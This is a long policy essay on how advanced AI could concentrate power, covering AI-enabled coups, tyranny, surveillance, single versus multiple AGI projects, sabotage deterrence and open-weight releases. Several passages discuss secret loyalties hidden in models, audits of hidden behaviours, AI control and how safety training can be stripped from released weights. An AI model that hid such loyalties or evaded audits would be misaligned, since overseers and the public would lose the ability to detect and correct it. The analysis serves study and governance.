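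Amodei is most worried about the Chinese Communist Party, because China combines advanced AI, an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. His next concern is democracies with advanced AI. They have laws and customs against turning the army or intelligence services on their own people, but AI could bypass these safeguards because it needs very few operators. He then lists undemocratic countries that host large data centres, since they could seize the machines, and finally AI companies. Companies lack a state's legitimacy and infrastructure, but they have AI expertise and could influence their millions of users.

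Amodei has a stake in this ranking, since he runs a company that sells AI to the American government and competes with Chinese developers. He acknowledges that it is awkward for him to judge AI companies. Such companies could reasonably rank higher, because one may have the strongest model for months before any government does.

### How such rule could become permanent

An AI-supported tyranny could last much longer than Nazi Germany or the Soviet Union, both of which fell. The formula for median survival time in Sotos's model also works for regimes. A regime with a 2 per cent chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 35 years. If AI reduced that yearly chance to 0.02 per cent, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 3,500 years.

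AI could remove many of the usual causes of a dictatorship's collapse. If it replaced generals and ministers, fewer insiders could plot against the ruler. Surveillance would make it harder for ordinary people to organise a revolt. Dictators also grow old and die, often without a successor who shares their aims, but an AI system could keep following a dead ruler's instructions. Foreign enemies would remain a threat unless the regime ruled the whole world or could deter them all.

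Even then, a regime could eventually fall. Its AI systems would need replacement, and a new version might have slightly different aims. The ruler might also lose control of the AI systems. But a regime could do irreversible harm without lasting forever. In a few centuries, it could decide who settles other planets, or destroy the knowledge and habits that self-government depends on.

### The problem with AI that obeys

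In *Symbiosis, not alignment*, the philosopher Simon Friederich (2023) argues that a fully aligned AI does what its operators want, "whatever that is". Alignment, the usual answer to the fear that AI will act against everyone's wishes, therefore does not protect against operators who want to do harm. If artificial general intelligence (AGI) that pursued its own goals could overpower humanity, a person who controlled an equally powerful AGI could do the same.

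Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, agree that there is a tension but think Friederich's argument overstates it. They argue that whether alignment is dangerous depends on whose goals the AI serves. An AI that serves only one group leaves everyone else unprotected, but one that gives weight to everyone's interests leaves nobody out. Partial alignment might also be good enough to prevent an AI takeover but too unreliable for a would-be dictator to use.

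An AI that changes its goals whenever its owner does is more useful to a dictator than one that keeps the goals it was given, because a dictator's plans may take years and change along the way. But an AI with fixed goals is harder to correct if its developers made a mistake.

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung think that several of the main existing alignment techniques probably make catastrophic misuse more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers, and the model is trained to give more of the kind they prefer. Anthropic's "constitutional AI" works similarly, but uses judgements that another AI makes from written principles. Developers use both methods to teach models to refuse harmful requests, but the same methods can teach a model to serve one person. Anthropic's researchers acknowledged that constitutional AI makes it easier to train "pernicious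 systems".

Representation engineering changes a model's internal activity directly. A developer can use it to make a model more honest or less inclined to seek power, but can just as easily do the reverse. Making a model "corrigible", so that people can correct it or shut it down, raises a similar problem, because whoever gains control of the model can change it to serve new ends.

Other approaches don't necessarily raise the risk of misuse. Robustness research tries to keep a model's behaviour stable when it gets unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs, which makes it harder for users to trick the model into helping them. But robustness would also preserve bad goals, such as a secret loyalty that nobody can train away. AI control uses monitoring and restrictions to limit what a model can do even if its goals are bad. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also suggest building AI with limited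 goals, or AI that follows learned habits instead of making long-term plans.

An alignment technique can be worth using even if it raises the risk of misuse, so Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung do not conclude that developers should give up on alignment. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* points to another connection between misuse and misalignment. People who stage a coup with AI have to trust it with enormous power, and they can't easily use other humans to keep it under control. If the AI's aims differ from theirs, they may have given it control of the country.

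Many social measures avoid the tradeoff. Slowing a race between companies, requiring outside risk assessments and making developers liable for harm could each reduce both dangers. But a government that itself wanted to misuse AI would have little reason to enforce them.

### Reasons to doubt the danger

Amodei gives two reasons why catastrophe might still happen if several countries or companies had AI of similar strength. If AI speeds up AI research, a small lead could grow until nobody can catch up. Even if no power could dominate the others, each could still oppress its own people, as the three superstates do in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

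The second reply seems stronger because it does not depend on how fast AI improves. Still, a world with several powers would be better than one with a single tyrant, since people could escape to another country and regimes would have to worry about foreign competition. It would also carry a greater risk of war between countries, perhaps for the reason given in Bostrom's "safe first strike" scenario. Martin, in *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, rates AI-driven war as more plausible than a worldwide totalitarian regime that cannot be removed. He considers such a regime unlikely, partly because totalitarian states have been rare, and thinks a modest increase in authoritarianism is more likely. He says his ratings are based on intuition, not rigorous evidence.

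Nuclear weapons might deter a country from using AI to conquer others, though Amodei argues that powerful AI might find hidden submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or attack the satellites that detect launches. Propaganda and surveillance might also let one country take over another without any clear moment at which to threaten a nuclear response. Nobody knows whether AI could do these things, and a government would need to be very confident of finding every submarine before risking its cities. Nuclear deterrence therefore seems a fairly good defence against open invasion, but it doesn't protect against a coup at home.

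Democratic institutions have resisted takeovers before, and coups almost never happen in mature democracies. When President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law in December 2024, parliament voted within hours to end it. Commanders later testified that he had ordered them to drag lawmakers out of the building, which he denied, but the soldiers did not do so. 80,000 Hours adds that nearly everyone has an interest in preventing extreme concentration of power, including most of today's powerful people.

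Hadshar replies that people may not act on that interest in time. Courts and parliaments developed to deal with events at human speed. A war or mass unemployment could distract the public, and rising returns on investment could make many of the elite rich enough to stop objecting. People may also struggle to tell ordinary corruption from a lasting change in who holds power. South Korea is evidence for both sides. Its institutions worked, but partly because soldiers held back, and autonomous weapons might not have.

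AI capabilities also spread. The best open-weight models are only months behind the strongest public ones, and competition gives ordinary customers steadily better AI. This makes a lasting monopoly less likely, but it doesn't guarantee a balance of power. A group that can run a million copies of a model is more powerful than one that can run only ten. Amodei argues that defending against AI-controlled drones or cyber attacks would need AI comparable to the attacker's in both quality and quantity. A lead of a few months could also be enough for a coup, though probably not for conquering the world unless AI progress were extremely fast.

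### Whether a secure ruler might govern well

Some people who worry about AI think that one person in full control might be less dangerous than many rivals with weapons of mass destruction. They argue that most cruelty by past rulers had a practical purpose. Landowners exploited serfs for income, and kings killed rivals out of fear for their own lives. Other disasters came from ignorance, as when Chinese officials reported harvests that did not exist. A ruler with obedient, superintelligent AI would not need anyone's labour or have to fear rivals, and could always get honest advice.

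Such a ruler could also be kind with almost no sacrifice. A person who cares only slightly about strangers may not give up much for them, but might happily make them all rich if it took a single instruction. Most people feel more goodwill than malice towards others, so most rulers in this position might do a great deal of good. They would also have centuries to reconsider their mistakes.

This argument is right that past dictators are an imperfect guide, because none of them was ever secure. But it assumes that the struggle for power is already over. Whoever wins may have had to be ruthless, and malevolent people may be more likely than others to seek power. Even supporters put the chance of a very bad outcome at between 1 and 10 per cent, and nobody could remove the ruler if it happened.

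A secure ruler may also have little reason to improve. People often change their minds because something has gone wrong or because others push back. A ruler who can have any pleasure at once and never has to listen to criticism may feel no need to change. Honest advice helps only a ruler who asks for it, and one who enjoys admiration could tell the AI to flatter him. A well-meaning ruler could also be wrong about something basic, such as whether animals or AI systems can suffer, and nobody else would have the power to correct the mistake.

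### Safeguards and what companies and governments have adopted

One safeguard is to train AI to refuse to help with a coup. Anthropic uses *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026) to train its general-access models. In it, Anthropic forbids Claude to help anyone seize illegitimate and extreme power, even at Anthropic's own request, and asks Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such attempts have always needed. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, rules out using its models to undermine participation in civic life.

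This is an attempt to give AI the role that soldiers played in Moscow and Seoul. But the constitution does not cover every specialised model, and the company can rewrite it. According to Banerjee, senior people at AI companies can also use "helpful-only" models, which are not trained to refuse harmful requests.

Audits could show whether a model follows its published rules. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour, including secret geopolitical loyalties, to test how well auditors do. The models' answers do not reveal these behaviours when an auditor asks about them. Researchers can use the models to compare auditing methods, but a real attacker might hide a loyalty more carefully than the researchers did.

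Outside auditors have gained better access in the past few months. In *An update on independent evaluators*, Anthropic (October 2026) announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI (November 2026) announced agreements with four organisations, including METR. The assessors publish their own findings, although both companies can remove some confidential information. This access makes it harder for executives to hide what they are doing, but the arrangements are voluntary.

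Government oversight has a different weakness. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, points out that the American executive branch has every reason to look for models loyal to a company or a foreign state, but no such reason to look for models loyal to the executive itself. All the government bodies able to test frontier models belong to the executive branch. In December 2026, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the month. The audits could help catch a disloyal company, but they do little about the conflict of interest because the companies made their commitments to the White House.

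Giving Congress and the courts their own auditors would address this more directly. Hadshar also wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have AI as good as the executive's, so that they can keep up. Amodei proposes a ban on using AI for domestic mass surveillance and propaganda, and oversight from outside the executive to prevent a handful of people from controlling a drone army. He also wants to end sales of advanced chips to China, and wants companies to promise not to build up private military equipment or let individuals secretly use huge amounts of computing power.

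Hadshar warns that a safeguard against one group can help another. If audits stop company executives from planting secret loyalties in AI systems, but nobody checks the AI that the president orders for the army, a coup by the president becomes relatively easier. She therefore prefers measures that help people understand what every powerful group is doing, such as rules that make companies and governments disclose what their AI can do, and public AI tools for checking facts.

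## When protection against small groups concentrates power

Hadshar warns that a safeguard against one group can help another, and this applies to more than coups. To stop a lone attacker from starting a plague, somebody needs the power to watch people, search them or refuse their requests, and whoever holds that power can misuse it. How much power this takes depends on how much the protection has to cover. A laboratory can check the backgrounds of people who handle dangerous germs without threatening anyone's freedom, but protecting against every weapon anyone might invent would take far more power.

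### What a general defence would require

Bostrom reviews the usual ways of keeping a dangerous technology from people who would misuse it, and finds that each works only in some cases. Governments can try to keep the information secret, but other scientists may rediscover it. Governments can also restrict materials, unless these are as common as the glass and metal in "easy nukes". They can threaten punishment, but this does not deter people who do not care what happens to them.

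Bostrom concludes that a general defence would need near-perfect preventive policing and strong global governance, both of which his semi-anarchic world lacks. If every state did this policing, it might be enough to deal with a Type-1 vulnerability, in which individuals or small groups can devastate civilisation. But a country might refuse to watch its citizens constantly, perhaps because its constitution protects their privacy. Bostrom thinks the rest of the world could not accept that refusal if one person there could release a germ that killed billions. He compares such a country, even one that governed itself admirably in other ways, to a failed state that shelters pirates.

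The policing would have to be extremely reliable. Bostrom's guess of one in a million implies that about 8,000 people would use such a germ. A system that caught 99.9 per cent of them would still miss eight. If it also wrongly flagged one innocent person in a thousand, it would flag about 8 million innocent people, or a thousand for every real attacker.

Watching citizens does much less to prevent wars between governments, and could make those wars worse. Bostrom points out that the bloodiest wars depended on modern states' ability to tax, conscript and persuade their own people.

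### The High-tech Panopticon

Bostrom describes a "High-tech Panopticon" to show what intensive surveillance might look like. The name comes from Jeremy Bentham's eighteenth-century design for a prison in which a guard could watch any inmate at any time. In Bostrom's version, everybody wears a "freedom tag" around the neck, with cameras and microphones pointing in all directions. AI interprets the recordings as they arrive and sends any that look suspicious to a "patriot monitoring station", where a "freedom officer" can question the wearer or send a drone or the police. People may take the tag off only in places that have enough sensors of their own. Software blurs intimate body parts and can hide faces and names until an investigator needs them, and AI and human supervisors watch the officers for signs of abuse. Names like "freedom tag" sound satirical, so Bostrom may not have meant the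 picture to be attractive.

He calculates that if the system cost about $140 per person per year, monitoring everyone on Earth would take less than 1 per cent of world GDP. For today's population, that would be about $1.2 trillion a year. The $140 is a price he thinks falling costs might soon make possible, not an estimate of the system's cost when he wrote. He adds that the system might pay for itself by nearly eliminating many kinds of crime.

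People might drift into such a system because each extra bit of monitoring is convenient, or they might demand it after a disaster. Bostrom imagines that if easy nukes had already destroyed a few great cities, there would be strong public support for locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

### Building it before anyone needs it

Bostrom doubts that governments could wait until a danger became obvious before acting. During the Cold War both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, yet decades of effort achieved only limited disarmament. A worldwide surveillance system would take many years to build, but governments might have only hours or days of warning about a new weapon. He imagines a laboratory publishing a result and, the next week, a blogger explaining how anyone could use it for mass destruction.

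One answer would be to build the system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. Bostrom concedes that this amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism", since a future government could switch it on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to agree before it operates, and showing each official only the information they need. He also argues that a careful project begun in calm times might reduce the risk of tyranny by removing the need for a worse one started in a panic.

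That last argument could also support the opposite conclusion. A government that seized power in a crisis would inherit a finished system that it would otherwise have needed years to build. An early start also helps less if nobody knows what to look for. Software trained before a weapon existed would have to recognise somebody preparing that weapon, without flagging millions of people who are only cooking or gardening.

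Bostrom lists other dangers. Despots could use the system to prevent rebellion, and an intolerant majority could use it against people with unpopular beliefs or unusual lives. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become bland and cautious. If a harmful ideology captured a world government, no other country would be left to show that something better was possible.

### What Bostrom does and does not recommend

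The paper's opening summary says that civilisation "would need a system of ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance" to deal with technologies that let individuals kill hundreds of millions. This is a claim about what a general defence would require if such technologies appeared, and it leaves open whether the benefits of that defence would outweigh its harms. Readers often overlook this distinction and take the paper as a plea for worldwide surveillance.

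His practical suggestions are much more modest. He would start with background checks in certain laboratories, better tracking of dangerous materials and stricter rules for companies that sell biological supplies. Governments could also have a few closely monitored companies make DNA, instead of letting anyone buy a machine that does it.

Still, he thinks his argument counts in favour of such powers, and that even some increase in the risk of totalitarianism might be worth accepting in return for protection, so critics who attack this position are attacking a view he holds.

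### Who would do the protecting

Hobson and Corry (2023), in *Existential security*, ask who would decide what humanity needs protection from. They are responding to the political scientist Nathan Sears, who proposed that governments treat humanity's survival as a security goal, as they do national survival. When a government declares a threat to the nation's survival, it can justify measures that people would normally reject. Humanity has no government to speak for it, so Hobson and Corry expect powerful states to claim the role. They fear that protection would become the work of "a global security elite" within existing international hierarchies, and point out that people have often invoked "humanity" and "civilisation" to justify violence against those they left out.

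Hobson and Corry also distinguish a threat, which is direct and close, from a risk, which is only the possibility of future harm. Emergency measures against a threat can end when the threat does, but measures against everything that might one day make a catastrophe possible have no obvious end. Hobson and Corry credit Cremer and Kemp (2021) with drawing attention to this problem in Bostrom's paper, and cite the same work for the point that talk of a single endangered humanity can hide how unequally people create the dangers and suffer from them.

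One can reply that a germ able to kill billions endangers people however anyone defines humanity. Bostrom also wants the new powers to cover only acts that a very large majority strongly opposes. These points address the worry about definitions well, but the worry about enforcement less well. Bostrom acknowledges that one dominant superpower could in theory meet his requirements by imposing its solution on others, and that the means need not be fully legitimate. Although he is describing what would prevent devastation and does not say he would welcome it, the elite that Hobson and Corry fear would meet his conditions.

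Surveillance would have drawbacks even if honest people ran it. The legal scholar Neil Richards argues that people need privacy to develop new ideas, because they often try out unusual beliefs alone or with friends before they can defend them in public. People who believed that surveillance had made catastrophe impossible might stop stockpiling vaccines or planning for emergencies, so any failure would do more damage. Surveillance would also give people who wanted to cause a disaster a good reason to seek jobs at the monitoring station.

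Better technology can reduce some of these drawbacks. For example, police who want to know which phone was near several crime scenes can compare encrypted lists of phone numbers and learn only the numbers that appear on every list. This works because the police know exactly what they are looking for. The same protection would be much harder to build into a system that watches everyone for any sign of a dangerous plan.

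### Whether a world government would do the job

Other critics doubt that a government with such powers would use them to reduce catastrophic risk. It could protect humanity only while it stayed in power, so it would have reason to treat dissent as a danger. It might suppress harmless inventions that could enrich its rivals. It would probably also want the most dangerous weapons for itself, and Bostrom suggests that a global institution might keep a nuclear arsenal in case a state tried to build one. A government able to solve a problem may also choose not to. Many governments that could tax fossil fuels subsidise them instead, because the subsidies please voters or well-organised industries.

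These critics would rather rely on cheap vaccines, protective equipment and other defences that people can use without a world government. Bostrom's defenders reply that a technology counts as a Type-1 vulnerability only if it would devastate civilisation despite such defences. They are right about the definition, but governments will not know in advance whether a new germ is that dangerous, and an unnecessary vaccine programme does far less harm than an unnecessary police state.

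Defenders also suggest that intense surveillance could last only until better protection was ready. This would work only if someone could make the government give up its powers. Democracies have a mixed record of giving up such powers. Several surveillance powers in the US Patriot Act lapsed in 2020, but France moved some of its emergency powers into ordinary law in 2017. A world government would face no foreign competitors and might be able to stop any opposition from organising, so it seems less likely than the US or France to let its powers lapse.

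### Whether dangerous weapons make a monopoly unavoidable

Some people who study the spread of AI reach a conclusion like Bostrom's for a different reason. They expect advanced AI to design cheap weapons that defenders cannot stop. The cost of training an AI system with any given ability falls over time, so more groups will be able to afford one each year, and preventing them from building one will require increasingly intrusive policing. They therefore think that whoever builds the first such systems, most likely the United States and China, would have to use their lead to keep everyone else from catching up, and that survival depends on this near-monopoly.

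Supporters of restricting AI doubt that other approaches would be enough. Defenders have to prepare for every weapon, while an attacker can release two germs at once or choose one that nobody has prepared for. Deterrence can work between a few governments, but not among thousands of groups, some with nothing to lose. Controlling materials might mean inspecting every laboratory on Earth, which could be as intrusive as restricting AI. Even if good defences were possible, somebody would have to hold a model back until they were in place, because nobody can recall it after its release.

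The last point is hard to answer, but it supports a delay, not a permanent monopoly. A permanent monopoly makes sense only if some cheap weapon has no adequate defence, and nobody knows whether that is true. If several countries or companies had AI of similar strength, they could also share defence without any of them ruling the others, although this would stop working if one got far ahead.

Restricting a technology also doesn't have to give one holder a monopoly. Nine states have nuclear weapons, and as far as anyone knows, no terrorist group has ever had one. This restriction has prevented the nuclear equivalent of a mass shooting, but the nine states are still a danger. Sotos's arithmetic applies here too, because moving a weapon from many fairly safe people to a few dangerous governments may not reduce the total risk.

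Even if only a few AI systems were that powerful, many people could have a say in how they were used. A legislature could vote on their goals, for example, and courts could hear complaints about them. But these arrangements would have to be in place before the systems became powerful enough to ignore them.

### One Western project or several

A more immediate question is whether Western countries should merge their AGI efforts into one project. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a research note that its authors call rough, compares one project with several.

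The most obvious benefit of a single project is that Western companies would no longer neglect safety to beat each other. Forethought thinks this benefit may be smaller than it looks, because teams inside one project can compete too, and regulation could slow a race between companies. Competition also has good effects, since companies examine each other's systems and may publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals.

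The effect on a race with China is harder to predict. If the United States pooled its AI chips, it might get further ahead and could then slow down at the most dangerous stage without losing its lead. But a single project might be bureaucratic and less inventive, and it might provoke China to pool its own chips or blockade Taiwan, which makes most of the advanced ones. Politicians who had justified the project as a way to beat China might also find it hard to pause. The best Chinese models are now only months behind, so even a modest loss of speed could use up much of the lead.

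A single project could improve security in some ways and worsen it in others. It would have fewer systems to protect and could get more help from intelligence agencies. But it would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it earlier and harder. If it were very large, it could have more employees and buildings to protect than several small projects combined. Forethought thinks centralising would probably do more to keep a model's weights (its trained parameters) from criminals and terrorists than from China, which would have both the skill and a stronger motive to steal them. On that view, a single project would be most likely to stop theft by small groups.

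Forethought is more confident that a single project would concentrate power. Competing companies have to sell access to their best systems to stay in business, but a project without competitors could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice wrongdoing or a secret loyalty in a model. The project would probably also work more closely with the government, because a president can pay much closer attention to one project than to five.

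A government could try to limit this by letting other companies adapt and sell the project's models, or by banning the project from political lobbying. Forethought doubts that such rules would constrain the project as much as competition would, because leaders can change a policy more easily than a company can ignore its rivals. It has seen no convincing explanation of what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring the checks on it.

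Forethought's best guess is that centralising AI development in one project would probably do more harm than good, mainly because it would concentrate power, but it stresses how uncertain this is. The guess might be wrong if governments could secure one project but not several, or if they failed to regulate a race between companies. Forethought also puts the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 per cent, and someone who thinks it much higher might accept more concentrated power in return for a slower race.

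Forethought disagrees with people who think a single project is inevitable and that the only sensible thing is therefore to design it well. Rising costs may reduce the number of projects, but if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. If one company pulled far ahead, a government could make it sell access cheaply or share slightly older models with its competitors. Forethought therefore thinks that choosing between one project and several matters less than getting a good version of either. Under one mixed design, a central project would train and test the most powerful models, then have to share nearly as powerful ones with many companies.

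Some critics compare a single project to the One Ring in J. R. R. Tolkien's *The Lord of the Rings*, which gives its owner the power to rule everyone and corrupts even people who want to do good with it. Real power can corrupt too. Most people behave reasonably well partly because they need others, who can criticise them or refuse to cooperate. A person or organisation that no longer needs anybody is free of that pressure.

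The critics add that the project would wrong everyone else even if its leaders stayed kind, because other people would live well only as long as those leaders allowed it, like slaves with a gentle master. They accept that circumstances might still justify such a project, but they would trust the decision more if the people making it openly admitted what was wrong with the project. An international coalition would be better than a single company, though it might still lack the consent of the public in its member countries. A few competing projects could still secretly agree to share control.

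### Rivals that sabotage each other

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) believe that AI often favours attackers, but they still oppose a monopoly on it. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They want to keep dangerous AI from terrorists and small hostile states, but they think an American attempt to build superintelligence alone would be a disaster. They argue that satellites could easily spot the data centre, and that China would act rather than wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the system.

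Hendrycks and colleagues expect the great powers to hold each other back by threatening sabotage. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state seemed close to gaining overwhelming AI power, another could spy on the project, secretly spoil its training runs, attack its computers openly or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. Building a large data centre underground would not be an easy defence, since it could take three to five times as long and saboteurs could attack the site during construction. Hendrycks and colleagues want governments to agree on what would trigger each response, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections so that nobody attacks an ordinary commercial service by mistake.

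*Against racing to AGI* (2025) regards deterrence as promising, mainly because it would slow both sides down rather than speed them up as a race would. But the paper also warns that sabotage could lead to war, and that deterrence would probably only delay progress. If AI projects became very hard to hack, the only remaining threat would be a missile attack, which would make the situation dangerously unstable. Like nuclear deterrence, AI deterrence also does little to protect people from their own government.

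Terrorists are harder to deter, so Hendrycks and colleagues want to limit terrorists' access to the technology. They propose treating advanced AI chips like enriched uranium. Sellers would need a licence and would report every resale, and inspectors would check that the chips were where they should be. The chips could also report their location and shut down if somebody smuggled them abroad. Companies would protect their models' weights from theft and block dangerous requests.

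This is far less intrusive than a camera around every neck, because it monitors a few large data centres rather than eight billion people. It would still give a few governments and chipmakers a good deal of control over who can use advanced AI. Anyone able to disable a smuggler's chips could also disable those of a dissident or a foreign competitor.

### The case for resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this kind of restriction would fail and make society more fragile. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that the knowledge needed to build capable AI is already widespread and the cost keeps falling. Criminals can ignore licensing rules. To keep restrictions working, governments would have to monitor more and more computers, including ones that ordinary businesses can afford.

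They also think non-proliferation would reduce competition and leave many products dependent on the same few models. One flaw could then affect all of them, as happened when computer worms spread through Microsoft Windows in the 2000s. A leak of one model's weights could defeat a strategy that relied on keeping them secret. And if only a few companies could build the best models, only their employees would have the deep access needed for some safety research.

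Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to invest in resilience instead, meaning society's ability to limit harm and recover from it. Their proposals include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers, better defences for hospitals and power grids, and stricter screening of DNA orders. They think most of these measures would help however AI develops. They are more cautious about encouraging open models and competition, which could make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and are prepared to change course if AI doesn't develop as they expect.

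*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, a 2026 essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that nuclear non-proliferation could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. It argues that AI has no equivalent obstacle and that restrictions can delay its spread by a few months at most. Governments that want more time would have to restrict open-weight models, then access to other models, and perhaps the movement of researchers. Each new technology could bring similar demands, so temporary measures against AI could lead to a permanent expansion of state power. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software because criminals might use it. It later relaxed the rules, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

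They admit that governments are bad at building resilience, because it requires legislators, agencies, companies and local services to act together for years. A president can restrict an AI company much faster, and this also looks fairer to voters because the burden falls on the company that created the danger. They also accept that AI may give hackers a temporary advantage, and that restricting access to the strongest models might help in the short run.

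Much of the disagreement is about whether controlling chips can limit dangerous AI the way controlling uranium limits nuclear weapons. It partly can for the most powerful models, because training them takes huge numbers of chips that few companies can make. Chip controls could also limit how many copies of a model a hostile group could run. But they do much less to stop someone from using a smaller model that is already public, and each improvement in efficiency lets people do more with fewer chips. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore have a better case when the danger comes from the newest and largest systems, and Narayanan and Kapoor do when it comes from abilities that have already spread.

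Narayanan and Kapoor seem too confident about biology. They argue that existing defences against bioterrorism will also work against attackers who use AI, but screening of DNA orders has been unreliable, and AI may help people evade it. On software, Hendrycks and colleagues rightly point out that power and water companies may leave known flaws unfixed for years. That is also a reason to make the investment Narayanan and Kapoor recommend. A few months' delay and better defences support each other, as Project Glasswing was meant to show. But a government may find the delay easier to arrange and neglect the defences.

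### Britain's proposed agreement on human control

At the end of November 2026, Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* lists four principles. AI should do "what we want", and people should be able to step in when it goes wrong. Developers should tell governments and the public about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage the risks. AI should benefit the public and stay out of the hands of "bad actors".

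Burnham was responding partly to a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute. According to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, the institute was highly uncertain but believed that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it, and it found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would work on much more capable systems. The institute plans to publish proposed international standards before the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, holds its next meeting, in Miami.

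Burnham wants the G20 to adopt his proposed "Manchester Compact" at its summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Britain will seek this agreement before introducing its own AI law. American support is doubtful. President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

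Even if every member signed, the compact as proposed would fall far short of what Bostrom thinks a general defence requires. It includes no way to force a state to comply when that state's security is at stake, and no system for stopping individuals who prepare an attack. Many people will find these limits reassuring. Independent checks could still be useful for less ambitious plans. They could help rivals confirm that a data centre is not training a forbidden system, as Hendrycks and colleagues want, and give outsiders some of the information needed to spot a company or government gathering too much power.

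The principle of human control does less to prevent tyranny. An AI system that obeys a dictator is under human control, and it does what "we" want if the dictator decides who "we" are. Burnham said that elected governments serving the public should shape AI's future, but the G20 includes China and Saudi Arabia, whose rulers do not face competitive national elections. Members could therefore sign a promise to keep humans in charge without agreeing on which humans or how to remove them.

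## Releasing model weights: wider access against central control

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, no company or government can ever control the model again. People worried about another group like Aum Shinrikyo will see publication as giving a dangerous tool to strangers, while those worried about a future dictator may see it as a way to make sure that other people have capable AI too.

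### What changes when the weights are public

When a company hosts a model, its own computers do the work and users only send requests. People who download an open-weight model run it on machines they own or rent. A hospital can use one without sending patients' records to anyone, and a small firm can adapt one to a language that large companies neglect. Researchers can study its internal workings. Users can also rely on the model staying the same, a benefit mentioned by Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

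Most of the safeguards on a hosted model are separate from the model. The company filters requests and answers, watches for suspicious patterns and bans users who cause trouble. None of these safeguards come with downloaded weights. Training the model to refuse harmful requests does change the weights, so that safeguard is included in the download, but anyone who has the weights can alter them. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that people can accidentally weaken a model's safety training when they adapt the model for a harmless purpose. Once one person has made an unsafe version, others can copy it.

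Nobody can undo the release of a model's weights, because a developer can ask websites to stop offering them but can't recall the copies people already have. In early 2023 Meta meant to share its first LLaMA model only with approved researchers, but somebody soon posted the weights online. A company can always release a closed model's weights later, so uncertainty about the model's dangers is a reason to wait. But waiting is also risky if a few people are gaining power in the meantime.

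### From OpenAI's founding to Meta's retreat

OpenAI's founders initially argued for wide access. In a December 2015 interview, Elon Musk said the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". Sam Altman compared this to the way ordinary people together contain the occasional villain. He thought many AI systems would be more likely to stop bad actors than a single system far more powerful than the rest.

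This assumes that many well-meaning users can stop a few bad ones. They may manage it with software, where defenders can find and fix flaws, but they can't recall a virus that one person has released. Some of OpenAI's founders also had early doubts. In January 2016 its chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wrote in an email that the company should become less open as it got closer to building advanced AI. He thought the "open" in its name meant sharing the benefits, not the science.

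In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), Bostrom thought that openness would mostly do good in the short run, and that developers should share their safety methods and goals. He considered sharing code and scientific results riskier, because it would let rivals catch up. A developer with only a small lead might then be unable to pause for safety work without losing it. But openness would make it harder for one group to keep AI's benefits for itself. Bostrom was mainly concerned with a race between developers, and wrote less about what murderous individuals might do with a finished model.

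In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the largest version of its language model GPT-2, partly for fear that people would use it to produce fake news. It published the model that November after finding no strong evidence of misuse. It then offered GPT-3 only as a hosted service, and in 2023 it declined to describe how it built GPT-4, citing both competition and safety. Both reasons may have been sincere, but a company that sells access to a model has a strong commercial reason to keep it closed. OpenAI did not publish the weights of another language model until gpt-oss in August 2025.

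Meta makes its money from advertising, so it could afford to give models away. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay called *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that open models would stop a few companies from holding all the power and would free Meta from depending on a competitor's technology. He also argued that keeping models closed would not keep them from China, because spies could steal them. If everyone had models of a similar generation, he thought, governments and large institutions could use their greater computing power to hold back bad actors.

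Meta has since become more cautious. In 2025 Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released, and in April 2026 the company offered its Muse Spark model only as a hosted service. Consensus Drift's *Open Weights and Sovereign AI* quotes an assessment that a Meta model "in its current form is not suitable for open sourcing". Meta still publishes some smaller models, including Muse Glimmer, which Hedlin (2026) links to in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* as an example of an open model that can run on a personal device.

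By then Chinese companies had taken the lead in open models. Many had started by building on Meta's Llama, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*, and publishing their own weights helped them win users abroad. Meta's releases therefore did spread power, but some of it went to companies in China, whose government Amodei fears most.

### How capability spreads

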